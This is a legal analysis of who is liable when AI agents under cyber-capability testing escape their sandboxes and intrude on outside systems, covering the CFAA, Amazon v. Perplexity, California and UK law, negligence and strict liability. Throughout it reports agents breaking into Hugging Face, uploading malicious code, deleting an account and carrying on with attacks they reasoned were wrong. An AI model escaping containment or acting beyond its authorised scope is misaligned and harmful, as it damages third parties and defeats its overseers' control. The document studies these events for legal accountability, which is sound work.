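The precedent Schneier had in mind is *United States v. Morris*, decided by a federal appeals court in New York in 1991. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer, getting in through software flaws and guessed passwords. He wanted to expose weak security without doing harm. The program spread far faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites.

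The court upheld Morris's conviction. The government had to prove that he intended to access computers without authorisation, but not that he intended the damage. Prosecutors would stress that he chose none of the individual targets and gave the program no further direction after releasing it. They would argue that a developer that starts an autonomous agent is in the same position.

The comparison with *Morris* favours the defence. Morris designed his program to get into other people's computers, and it did. He misjudged only how fast it would spread. OpenAI built a sandbox to keep its agents away from outsiders, and Anthropic and Irregular thought theirs had no outside connection. *Morris* would be a much closer precedent if a developer released an agent onto the internet with orders to break into whatever it found.

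In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court in Georgia found that the claimant had adequately alleged intent under the CFAA after Porsche sent out a remote software update that caused unintended damage. The decision helps claimants because it shows that a company can access a computer through automated software and be liable for results it never wanted. It is of limited use to them, though, because the court was assuming that the allegations were true, as courts do at that early stage, and because Porsche had chosen to send the update to those cars.

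Cohen and colleagues conclude that CFAA liability makes sense whether one blames a rogue AI or the humans who switched off its safeguards. *Morris* and *Bowen* do not give a claimant support for so broad a conclusion, because in both cases a person or company had decided to put software on other people's machines before something went wrong.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to an AI agent. The case concerned shopping through Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's own computer, and its optional Assistant can find and buy goods. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating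 the site.

Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that its AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. It later tried technical blocks and sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop. Perplexity declined to identify the Assistant in the user-agent string, a label that a browser sends to each website. Identifying it would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and its California counterpart, CDAFA. In March 2026 a district judge called the question close but granted a preliminary injunction, which applies until the case is decided.

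The appeals court threw out the order. It found that only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated with Amazon's servers. It also decided that the user, rather than Perplexity, had used the Assistant as a tool to get in. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read that word to mean a person and considered the Assistant a tool, however advanced.

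Two earlier decisions supported different conclusions. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for having messages sent through Facebook, but Ropes & Gray, another law firm, notes that the court concentrated on authorisation and more or less assumed access. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a district court found no access by a browser extension that only gathered data Meta had already sent to the user. The Assistant did more than that extension, but in both cases the maker's servers had no contact with the website.

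The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The same wording applies to civil claims, so the rule does too. If Perplexity were liable, its customers might be guilty of a crime for helping it.

According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the court ruled only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and sent the case back for further proceedings. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists questions that the judges did not decide, including whether Perplexity lacked authorisation, whether Amazon lost $5,000, and whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself be accessing a site. The judges also left open claims in tort and said that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service.

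McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision as a better precedent than the one it replaced. In comments on the same page, the law professor Eric Goldman is less comfortable. He expects courts to examine closely what each provider does for its users, and to treat the provider as the legally relevant actor once its role passes a threshold that is not yet known.

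### When the tester is the only user

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning probably does not protect a developer that tests its own agent. The court sided with Perplexity because a customer gave the Assistant its task and the customer's computer contacted Amazon. When OpenAI tested its models, it set the task and ran the agents on machines it controlled, with no outside user involved in their contact with Hugging Face. On the court's reasoning, the user of an agent under test is the company running the test. Ropes & Gray warns that a court may reach a different result when an agent contacts a third party's servers directly, and Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid such connections.

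Treating an agent as a tool helps a claimant prove access but makes intent harder to prove. A court then has no reason to consider the agent's intentions, so the claimant has to find intent among the developer's staff. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, points out that the judges never had to consider the "intent" of the AI, since users operated the tool. Perplexity's users meant to visit Amazon, whereas in a case about an escaped agent, no person meant to visit Hugging Face.

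A developer might also argue that no person accessed the computer. The Ninth Circuit described a user who accesses a website with the Assistant's help to carry out specific acts, whereas OpenAI's staff directed no acts against Hugging Face. Judges may be reluctant to accept that an intrusion can happen without a person committing it, but the rule of lenity gives the argument some support.

An evaluator could be wrong to assume that liability under the CFAA falls on the developer and not on itself. In AISI's July test, AISI set the tasks and ran the agents, while Anthropic supplied the model. Under the reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, AISI seems to be in the user's position and Anthropic in Perplexity's. In the Irregular exercises, who holds which position may depend on who started each run and whose machines sent the traffic.

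### The three routes under the CFAA

**Escape.** The Hugging Face intrusion has every element that computer-intrusion laws require except intent. The agents entered private servers without authorisation, took information and altered a code repository, and the clean-up was expensive. The containment is evidence against intent, because a company that tries to keep its agents in does not usually mean them to get out. The restart on 7 July makes it harder for OpenAI to deny carelessness, but does little to show intent.

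For some of the smaller intrusions, even the lack of authorisation is less clear. OpenAI could argue that taking over the Modal customer's exposed program was like reading a public web page. A court would probably distinguish reading what a server offers to everyone from making somebody else's program run an attack.

Anthropic's and Irregular's staff mistakenly believed that the exercises were offline. That mistake caused the incidents, but it is also the main defence to a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), because someone who thinks a computer is part of a closed exercise does not intend to access a stranger's computer. Poor checking of the connection would not change this, because carelessness does not amount to intent.

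The incidents also differ in the harm they caused. Claude Opus 4.7 caused damage when it deleted a user's account, because this impaired the availability of data. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded ran on 15 systems, above the threshold of ten that can turn a damage offence into a felony, but these were probably machines that security companies use to examine such packages. Leaked credentials are a loss of secrecy, while the definition of damage mentions only integrity and availability, so a prosecutor would need to show that the package impaired one of these on at least ten of the machines.

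AISI's staff deliberately connected its agents to the internet and knew the agents would contact outside computers, so AISI comes closer to intentional access than OpenAI or Anthropic does. But AISI's access is harder to call unauthorised, because GitHub lets the public open accounts and open-source projects commonly invite strangers to propose changes to their code. The agents broke GitHub's terms of service, but after *Van Buren* a breach of terms is a weak basis for a hacking charge.

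Paragraph (a)(5)(A) fits the malicious code better, because it covers harmful transmissions without requiring access, and the CFAA also punishes attempts. However, the paragraph requires intent to cause damage, which AISI's staff did not have. The CFAA's exemption for lawfully authorised work by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies covers only American agencies, so it would not protect AISI, a British institute. A claimant who sued AISI in the United States would first have to overcome foreign state immunity.

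Evidence of intent and evidence of unauthorised entry tend to come from different incidents. OpenAI's agents clearly broke into systems, but against the company's wishes. AISI wanted its agents online, but they mostly accessed systems open to the public. A developer would be most at risk under the CFAA if it gave an agent open internet access, knew that the agent broke into private systems and kept running it.

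### The civil claim and its limits

Subsection (g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator for compensation or an injunction. The claimant must also show that the violation involved one of five listed kinds of harm. For most companies, the relevant kind is losses of at least $5,000 in a year. If that is the only listed harm, the claimant can recover only economic damages.

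Hugging Face should meet the $5,000 threshold, since a few days of outside forensic work could cost more than that. Smaller victims may fall short. For example, the maintainer of the project that AISI's agent targeted may have spent some hours dealing with false accounts and bad code, and that time might not be worth $5,000. The two companies that did not notice Anthropic's models until Anthropic told them can still count the cost of investigating afterwards.

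Ryanair sued Booking Holdings over flight data taken from a part of Ryanair's website that required a login. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* recounts that Booking asked the court to dismiss the case, disputing which parties the CFAA applies to. The Delaware court let the claim proceed on the basis that a company can be liable for inducing somebody else's access. A jury found against Booking in 2024, but in January 2025 the judge set the verdict aside because Ryanair had not met the threshold of $5,000 in qualifying loss. A claimant could use inducement to pursue a developer whose model an evaluator was running, though inducement normally implies that the developer wanted the access.

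Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims could sue under subsection (g) on theories of recklessness or foreseeability. Foreseeability alone will not be enough, because the claimant has to prove the same violation as a prosecutor would, including intentional access, although the standard of proof is lower in a civil case.

Subsection (g) also bars claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software. A developer would argue that this covers a complaint about a badly trained model or a sandbox that failed to contain it. The claimant would reply that the complaint is about how the company ran the test, not how it designed the software. Even if that argument succeeds, the complaint is still one of negligence, which is covered by a separate body of law outside the CFAA.

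Victims can sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. Hugging Face has until about July 2028, so its decision not to take legal action for now does little to limit its options under this statute.

### Signals from prosecutors

On 2 June 2026, six weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA and the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally. This specifically includes people who use AI agents to take data unlawfully when the data is then used for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

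The order changes less than Cohen and colleagues suggest when they write that companies testing agents with weaker safeguards may now face legal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. A president can tell prosecutors which cases to bring first but cannot remove an element from a crime. Section 4 applies to illegal access, so the question of intent remains. The order also creates no rights that a victim could enforce, and it includes a commitment not to burden the AI industry with regulation.

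Officials have since sounded cautious. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models specifically to commit a crime. That approach would cover none of the known test incidents. Attorney General Todd Blanche promised more broadly to investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. The FBI had announced no investigation when the Los Angeles Times reported these remarks.

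Former prosecutors disagree in the same report. Michael Zweiback, who led a cybercrime section in the Los Angeles federal prosecutor's office, thinks the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly. He thinks the department would have to decide whether to prosecute one as a warning to others. Kiran Raj thinks it would be a big stretch to say that the companies intended any of this. Sid Mody, another former cybercrime prosecutor, thinks the law could develop in several directions.

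Raj's reading of the statute is stronger on the facts now public. Zweiback's point still matters to companies, because an investigation can be costly even without a conviction. Prosecutors can demand internal messages, which is where they would find any evidence of knowledge. Political attitudes could also change quickly if the victim were a hospital or the agent came from abroad. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion, people would call it dangerous espionage.

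### California and the United Kingdom

California's CDAFA is broader than the CFAA in ways that help a claimant. It applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes" it to be accessed, and it defines access to include causing a computer to receive input or process data. That wording fits a company that started an agent but did not steer it. CDAFA has no $5,000 threshold, allows punitive damages in serious cases, and lets courts award claimants their lawyers' fees. The legal advocacy group LASST has relied on CDAFA in a suit over the 2026 incidents.

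In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that access may be broader under CDAFA, but this made no difference to the result. The court still looked for the person who accessed the computer or caused the access, and concluded that this was the user. In a test, the developer or evaluator causes the access. This makes CDAFA the more promising statute for victims. California's courts, which have the final word on its meaning, might also read it more generously than the Ninth Circuit did.

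"Knowingly" is somewhat easier to prove than "intentionally", but it remains an obstacle. In California's criminal code, the word requires knowledge of the facts, not knowledge that the conduct is illegal. A claimant would still need to show that someone at the company knew agents were getting into outside systems. AB 316, the state law that stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, does not remove the need to prove this. In civil cases, CDAFA attributes a child's hacking to the parents, but it has no equivalent rule for software.

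The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 raises similar problems. A person commits its basic offence by making a computer perform a function with intent to get access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The intent does not have to be directed at a particular computer, which would help in prosecuting someone who sent an agent to break into whatever it could find. But testers who thought they were attacking their own machines did not know of any unauthorised access.

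A more serious offence covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the person must also know that the act is unauthorised. Under the CFAA too, recklessness does not replace the other mental element. Causing an act counts as doing it, so a tester's indirect role would be less of an obstacle to liability than the tester's lack of knowledge. The Act gives victims no civil claim.

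Mishcon de Reya raises the question of whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm online. Parliament has not made it one, which the firm identifies as a possible gap in the law. AISI's test is an awkward example for the British government because, if anyone was careless, it was a public body.

### The Hawley and Murphy bill

Two US senators want to close the equivalent gap in US law. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified at a hearing on 30 September that current law is a poor fit for hacking that no human intended. The next day, Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act.

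The bill would amend the CFAA to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, of an agent's hacking capabilities and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either group. Hawley has also said that the bill would raise criminal penalties, MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports.

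This would remove a protection developers have now, because nobody would need to prove that they intended the access. A company running a cyber evaluation can hardly deny knowing that its model might hack, since that is what it is measuring. The argument would therefore be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. "Had reason to know" is close to a negligence standard, which is unusually low for a crime that could send executives to prison.

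The rule for operators is less clear. As MeriTalk describes it, an operator needs to know only that it is running the agent, and the recklessness seems to be the agent's. 葉 describes a stricter test, in which prosecutors must prove the operator knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage. An evaluator that saw no warning signs might be liable only under MeriTalk's version. That version would also require courts to decide whether software can be reckless, a word Anthropic has already used about its own models.

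The bill's prospects are uncertain. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The bill was still a proposal on 9 November, when the law firm Dickinson Wright discussed it in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Even if Congress passes it, the test incidents of 2026 would stay under the existing offences, because the Constitution forbids criminal punishment for conduct that was not a crime at the time. Most victims of those incidents will need a legal theory that does not depend on intent.

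## Negligence, product liability and strict liability

A victim who sues in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by being less careful than a reasonable person, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. The victim does not have to prove that anyone intended an intrusion. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. In most of the 2026 incidents, claimants have a good case that somebody was careless, but they will find it harder to show that negligence law covers the kind of loss they suffered.

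### Duty to strangers and the economic loss rule

People generally owe strangers reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm, meaning bodily injury or damage to property. If a developer's agent shut down a hospital's ventilators, the developer would owe this duty to patients it had never heard of.

Under the economic loss rule, a company usually has no duty to avoid carelessly costing a stranger money unless it also injures someone or damages the stranger's property. Judges fear that one careless act could otherwise lead to unlimited claims. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied the rule to nearby businesses that lost customers when residents moved away because of a huge gas leak at Aliso Canyon. English courts apply a similar rule.

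Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, imagines a famous stock trader whose pet parrot escapes and starts making clever-sounding remarks about the markets. Someone buys shares on the parrot's advice and loses money. The trader owes that person nothing, and Ramakrishnan thinks current doctrine would treat a badly tested AI agent that defrauds people the same way.

Hugging Face is in a better position than the parrot's listener because it had to rebuild machines after the attack, so it can argue that OpenAI's agents damaged its property. American courts have disagreed about whether corrupted data, or a compromised server that still works, counts as damaged property. Hugging Face could add that it was the direct target, unlike the shops near the gas leak, so allowing its claim would not mean allowing claims from everyone who lost business that week. A company whose files an agent only read has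 a weaker case, because its loss is mostly the cost of investigating.

Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty to fill the gap. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. He relies partly on *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*, in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee responsible. The loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known that this employee might commit fraud. A claimant could compare the bank to OpenAI, whose staff had seen agents getting past their limits weeks before the attack. A court would still have to be bold to extend a rule about supervising employees to software, particularly software that the developer never released.

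### Breach and the Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

Suppose an evaluator is about to run a batch of capture-the-flag exercises on a network that should have no internet connection. Before the run, an engineer could log in to a machine inside the network, try every available route to the outside, and have a colleague confirm that each attempt fails. The following numbers are invented:

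- The check costs $2,000 in staff time.
- Without it, there is a 1 in 500 chance that the network is open and an agent harms an outsider.
- The harm would cost the outsider $3 million.

The expected loss is $3 million divided by 500, or $6,000. If the check catches nine faults out of ten, it prevents $5,400 of expected loss at a cost of $2,000, so a reasonable evaluator would carry it out. The check would not be worth its cost if the chance of harm were below about 1 in 1,350.

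Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, which gives a rough rate for real tests of one in 23,500. At that rate, and with the same assumed loss, a check prevents only about $115 of expected loss per run, so a $2,000 check before every run would be excessive. But one check covers every run on the same network, so it prevents more expected loss than it costs once there are at least 18 runs. A court would also ask what the evaluator should have estimated beforehand, when nobody knew the rate.

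Warnings raise the probability of harm that a careful company would assume. If OpenAI should have put the chance of another harmful escape at one in ten when it restarted its tests on 7 July, then with the same assumed loss it should have been willing to spend up to $300,000 on a precaution that would have prevented one. OpenAI would answer that the real burden was delay to valuable research. It has acknowledged that its new safeguards may slow research (Romano 2026, *AI Running Wild*).

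Few juries do this calculation. Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. The formula is more useful to lawyers and judges, and to a company deciding which precautions it could later justify omitting.

### Removed safeguards and missed warnings

Alston & Bird list disabled safety controls and ignored warnings among the facts that could help prove knowledge or intent under the CFAA. These facts are more useful in a negligence case, where the claimant does not have to show that anyone knew of the intrusion. The claimant would argue that it was careless to disable the safety controls and then miss signs that agents were getting out.

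The developer would reply that it had to remove the filters to measure the model, and that it protected outsiders by isolating the test. This is a good answer to the complaint about filters, and AISI calls removing them common, but common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held tug owners responsible for lacking working radios, even though most of the industry had none.

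The reply also makes the isolation more important, because a company that removes one of two protections has to be more careful with the other. The need to measure capability does not explain the other failures. A company can use a monitor that only alerts staff, and can confirm that the network is closed, without limiting the capabilities being measured.

On the public facts, the case for breach is strongest in the Irregular exercises, where the missing check would have taken little effort. OpenAI has a reasonable defence for the first escape but a much weaker one for restarting the tests on 7 July. AISI was slow to reconsider open internet access, but a negligence claim against it would fail without proof of harm.

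### Causation, proof and shared fault

A claimant must show that the loss resulted from the careless part of the defendant's conduct. Gabriel Weil, a Houston law professor, argues that this will often be difficult with AI. A claimant might prove that a developer tested a model too little, but not that more testing would have revealed the fault.

The 2026 incidents mostly avoid this problem because the alleged carelessness concerns networks and staff decisions. Without the open connection, the agents in Irregular's exercises could not have reached anyone. If OpenAI had not restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, the agents being evaluated would not have attacked Hugging Face four days later. Causation is less certain for the missing monitor, because OpenAI could dispute whether staff would have acted on an earlier alert in time, though it is unlikely to argue that they would have ignored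 it.

Courts can also relax the rule on proving causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the risk of a certain kind of accident, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

Smaller victims may not have the money to investigate how a developer ran its tests. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court could infer fault from the circumstances, as when an autonomous car runs a red light. Ramakrishnan wants a similar rule for AI malfunctions, under which a clearly wrongful act by a model would get a claim to a jury. He also warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have published much of the evidence that a claimant would use against them, and another company's lawyers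 might advise it to publish less.

Negligence claimants must also prove actual harm. Hugging Face can produce its bills for forensic work, but a person whose chat history an agent read may have no measurable loss. Since *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), federal courts have generally refused damages for the mere risk that someone will misuse data later.

Several parties may be at fault, including the affected organisation. Suppose an agent gets into an organisation's system through a weak password and causes $1 million of economic loss. A jury puts 60% of the fault on the developer, 30% on the evaluator and 10% on the organisation. In California the organisation would lose its 10% but could collect the other $900,000 from either defendant, and the two defendants would then divide that amount between themselves under the law or their contract. Some other states give nothing to a claimant who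 is mostly at fault. A weak password will probably reduce an award without defeating the claim, because a company that tests whether its models can exploit weak passwords can expect some outsiders to have them.

Ramakrishnan suggests that evaluators and other suppliers should perhaps be liable only for gross negligence or recklessness, and that non-profit safety testers might need complete immunity. That would protect the people who look for dangers, but an affected organisation would then depend more on proving that the developer itself was careless.

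### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) acknowledges that no defendant had yet won with this argument. It gives the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a discount. The airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI behaved. Amendments in September 2025 clarified that defendants could still present other defences.

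Defendants can therefore still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. OpenAI could not defend itself in a California court merely by saying that the agents acted on their own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen them finding an unknown flaw. Lawyers will dispute where the line falls between the forbidden argument and the permitted one. In the Irregular cases, Anthropic and Irregular could each argue that the other was at fault, but neither could use the model's autonomy as a defence.

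AB 316 also gives victims no new claim and does not change the economic loss rule, so the hardest part of a negligence case remains. Lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island have also proposed AI liability bills, but neither state had enacted its proposal by the end of 2025. Rhode Island's would have gone further than AB 316 by making developers strictly liable for some harms to people who had not used the model.

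### Whether a test model is a product

Product liability lets someone injured by a defective product sue its maker or seller, in some cases without proving carelessness. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. A federal trial court held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) that a chatbot was a product, and a Missouri appeals court reached the same conclusion about the ride-hailing app Lyft.

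Even if AI models are products, product liability rules cover only those that a business sells or otherwise distributes. Ramakrishnan concludes that the rules do not cover a model that a developer uses internally or gives to a trusted outsider for testing. On that view, they clearly do not cover OpenAI's internal research model.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol are harder cases because their developers also sell them. A claimant could argue that the tendency to carry on against real targets was a defect in the model that customers buy. The developer would answer that the copy that did the damage was running in a test, without the safeguards that customers get. The developer probably has the better argument, because the claim depends on the developer having distributed the product that caused the harm. Even if the claim survived that objection, the economic loss rule would limit it.

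### The EU's revised product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether people download it or use it through the cloud, and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. Claimants do not have to prove fault. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the incidents of summer 2026.

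The directive could cover some unreleased models that American law would not. Its definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use, and "putting into service" includes the first commercial use in the EU of something never sold there. A developer that ran an unreleased model in a European data centre might therefore be covered, although it could argue that a safety test is not a commercial use. A test run entirely in the United States would be much harder to bring within the definition.

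For most affected organisations the directive offers little, because only natural persons have a right to compensation. They can claim for:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless they used it exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that they did not use for professional purposes.

Pure economic loss and invasions of privacy do not count as damage on their own. If the July attack happened again in 2027, Hugging Face could not recover its clean-up costs under the directive. The user whose private file the agents copied could not recover either, because the directive does not treat a leak as destruction of data. A person whose account an agent deleted, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in one run, might have a claim if the account held personal data and nobody could restore it free of charge.

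Companies may still be able to claim indirectly, because anyone who has taken over an injured person's rights by law or contract can bring that person's claim. A platform or insurer that compensated users might therefore be able to recover what it paid. Companies can also sue under each country's ordinary liability law. French law, for instance, has no general bar on recovering purely economic loss.

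Manufacturers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the most advanced knowledge available at the time. A developer could not rely on its own staff's ignorance, and after the publications of 2026 it would struggle to argue that reckless behaviour by agents could not have been discovered.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage it causes even if it took every precaution. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that the same rule should apply to advanced AI, because some risk to digital infrastructure remains however careful a company is. He regards the OpenAI intrusions as a perfect example.

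American courts often use six factors from the Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the case law, to decide which activities qualify. The table applies them to cyber evaluations that developers or evaluators run without production safeguards.

| Factor | Application to cyber evaluations | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of harm to people, land or belongings | Known break-ins are rare per run and have mostly affected data | Defendant |
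| Likelihood that any harm will be great | Modest so far, but similar agents could reach a hospital or power company | Unclear |
| Whether reasonable care can remove the risk | A network check would prevent many open paths, and full disconnection would prevent most escapes | Defendant |
| How common the activity is | Mostly AI developers and specialist evaluators carry it out | Claimant |
| Whether the location is suitable | A sealed network is suitable, but one with a link to the internet is less so | Depends on the test |
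| Value to the community compared with the danger | The tests show what protection a model needs | Defendant |

The newer Third Restatement reduces these to two conditions. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical harm, not stolen data or financial loss. Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

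Under the third factor, the better claimants prove that a simple check would have prevented an intrusion, the harder it is for them to argue that care could not remove the danger. They can plead negligence and strict liability in the alternative, but evidence for one will often weaken the other. Strict liability fits best when agents escape through an unknown flaw despite careful containment, which is also when a negligence claim is most likely to fail.

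### Weil's proposal and its critics

Weil thinks negligence is too narrow a test for advanced AI. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he imagines running somebody over in his SUV. A court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to others. Similarly, a court may examine how a developer ran a test without asking whether it should have trained such a model at all. Strict liability would make the developer consider whether to train the model, because it would have to pay for the harm even if it had run the test carefully.

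In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil adds a second proposal, that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases, even if nobody acted with malice or recklessness, to cover the risk of catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He believes that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such catastrophes, so ordinary damages can't deter developers enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a kind of intrusion typically costs its victim $1 million, but one in every thousand becomes a $100 billion disaster that the developer could never pay for. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million per intrusion, and on Weil's reasoning the award should reflect that.

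Such an award would be a hundred times the actual loss. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensatory damages will satisfy the Constitution. To set the award, a court would also have to estimate the odds of a catastrophe that has never happened, and its size would depend almost entirely on that estimate.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that AI developers do not capture all the benefits of their models. If they had to pay for all the harm, they might withhold useful abilities, such as answering medical questions. Weil's answer, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), is that governments should subsidise the beneficial work directly. Ramakrishnan replies that even a well-subsidised developer would have reason to restrict any ability that might lead to a claim.

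This objection is weaker for cyber evaluations than for chatbots. Many of Ramakrishnan's examples involve customers who misuse a model or rely on it, but no customer took part in the test intrusions. A strictly liable developer might run fewer tests, but it could also isolate them better, which would often cost less than losing the information they provide. The threat is more serious for smaller evaluators, since one large claim could put them out of business.

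Legislatures could adopt strict liability without waiting for the courts. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has published a model bill that would let victims of frontier AI sue, individually or as a class, within six years of discovering an injury. The bill would leave negligence and product liability claims in place.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that laws that depend on intent could leave companies that use AI agents free of liability, because today's agents do not have intentions as humans do. They propose that courts hold the people and companies behind the AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care. This approach suits a negligence claim by Hugging Face, but a court cannot remove the CFAA's requirement of intent.

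*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) would let courts treat an AI's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without making the AI a legal person. The paper draws on experiments in which agents kept pursuing goals and formed their own strategies. The agents that joined the Hugging Face attack despite reasoning that it was wrong also support its argument, but Anthropic's retreat from its claims about Claude's beliefs is a reason for caution.

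The choice could affect whether victims are paid. If a court treated the agents' conduct as intentional and attributed it to OpenAI, Hugging Face could sue for trespass to chattels, the intentional tort of interfering with someone's belongings, and might avoid the economic loss rule. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty would help victims without requiring a court to decide what an agent intended. Under it, a court would ask whether the agent did something that would be a crime or intentional tort if a person did it, and then whether the developer took reasonable care to prevent it.

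## Lawsuits and state enforcement against the developers

Since the July intrusion, plaintiffs have filed three lawsuits over AI agents that reached outsiders' systems. A legal non-profit brought the first, a coalition of campaign groups the second and the State of California the third. All three rest on California's Unfair Competition Law, and nobody whose systems the agents entered is among the plaintiffs. Florida has also asked a court to restrict OpenAI, in an older case about ChatGPT.

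| Who acted | Where and when | Legal basis | What they want | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 state attorneys general | Letter to OpenAI, released 4 August | Possible breaches of consumer-protection and data-privacy laws | Preservation of evidence; an end to the tests | No joint lawsuit reported |
| Alabama | Subpoena to OpenAI, 24 August | Deceptive Trade Practices Act | Documents and data | Investigation; no lawsuit over the intrusion reported |
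| Florida | Highlands County circuit court; lawsuit 1 June, motion 28 September | Deceptive trade practices, negligence, product defects, public nuisance and others | No new OpenAI models without outside approval; limits on ChatGPT | Motion pending on 12 November |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | San Francisco Superior Court, 29 September | Unfair competition, based partly on CDAFA | Injunction against OpenAI; no damages | No ruling reported |
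| Public Citizen and three other non-profits | San Francisco Superior Court, 12 November | Unfair competition, based partly on public nuisance | Ban on more capable models at five developers | No ruling reported |
| California | San Francisco Superior Court, 16 November | Unfair competition; public nuisance | Injunction against OpenAI, abatement, penalties, surrender of profits | No ruling reported |

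### Why Hugging Face has not sued

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, made two public requests of OpenAI in late July instead of suing. He asked for the complete record of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power so that researchers could build better defences. Jacobs (2026) reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that Delangue was not asking for cash. The figure was not a legal claim or an estimate of loss from the intrusion. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*.

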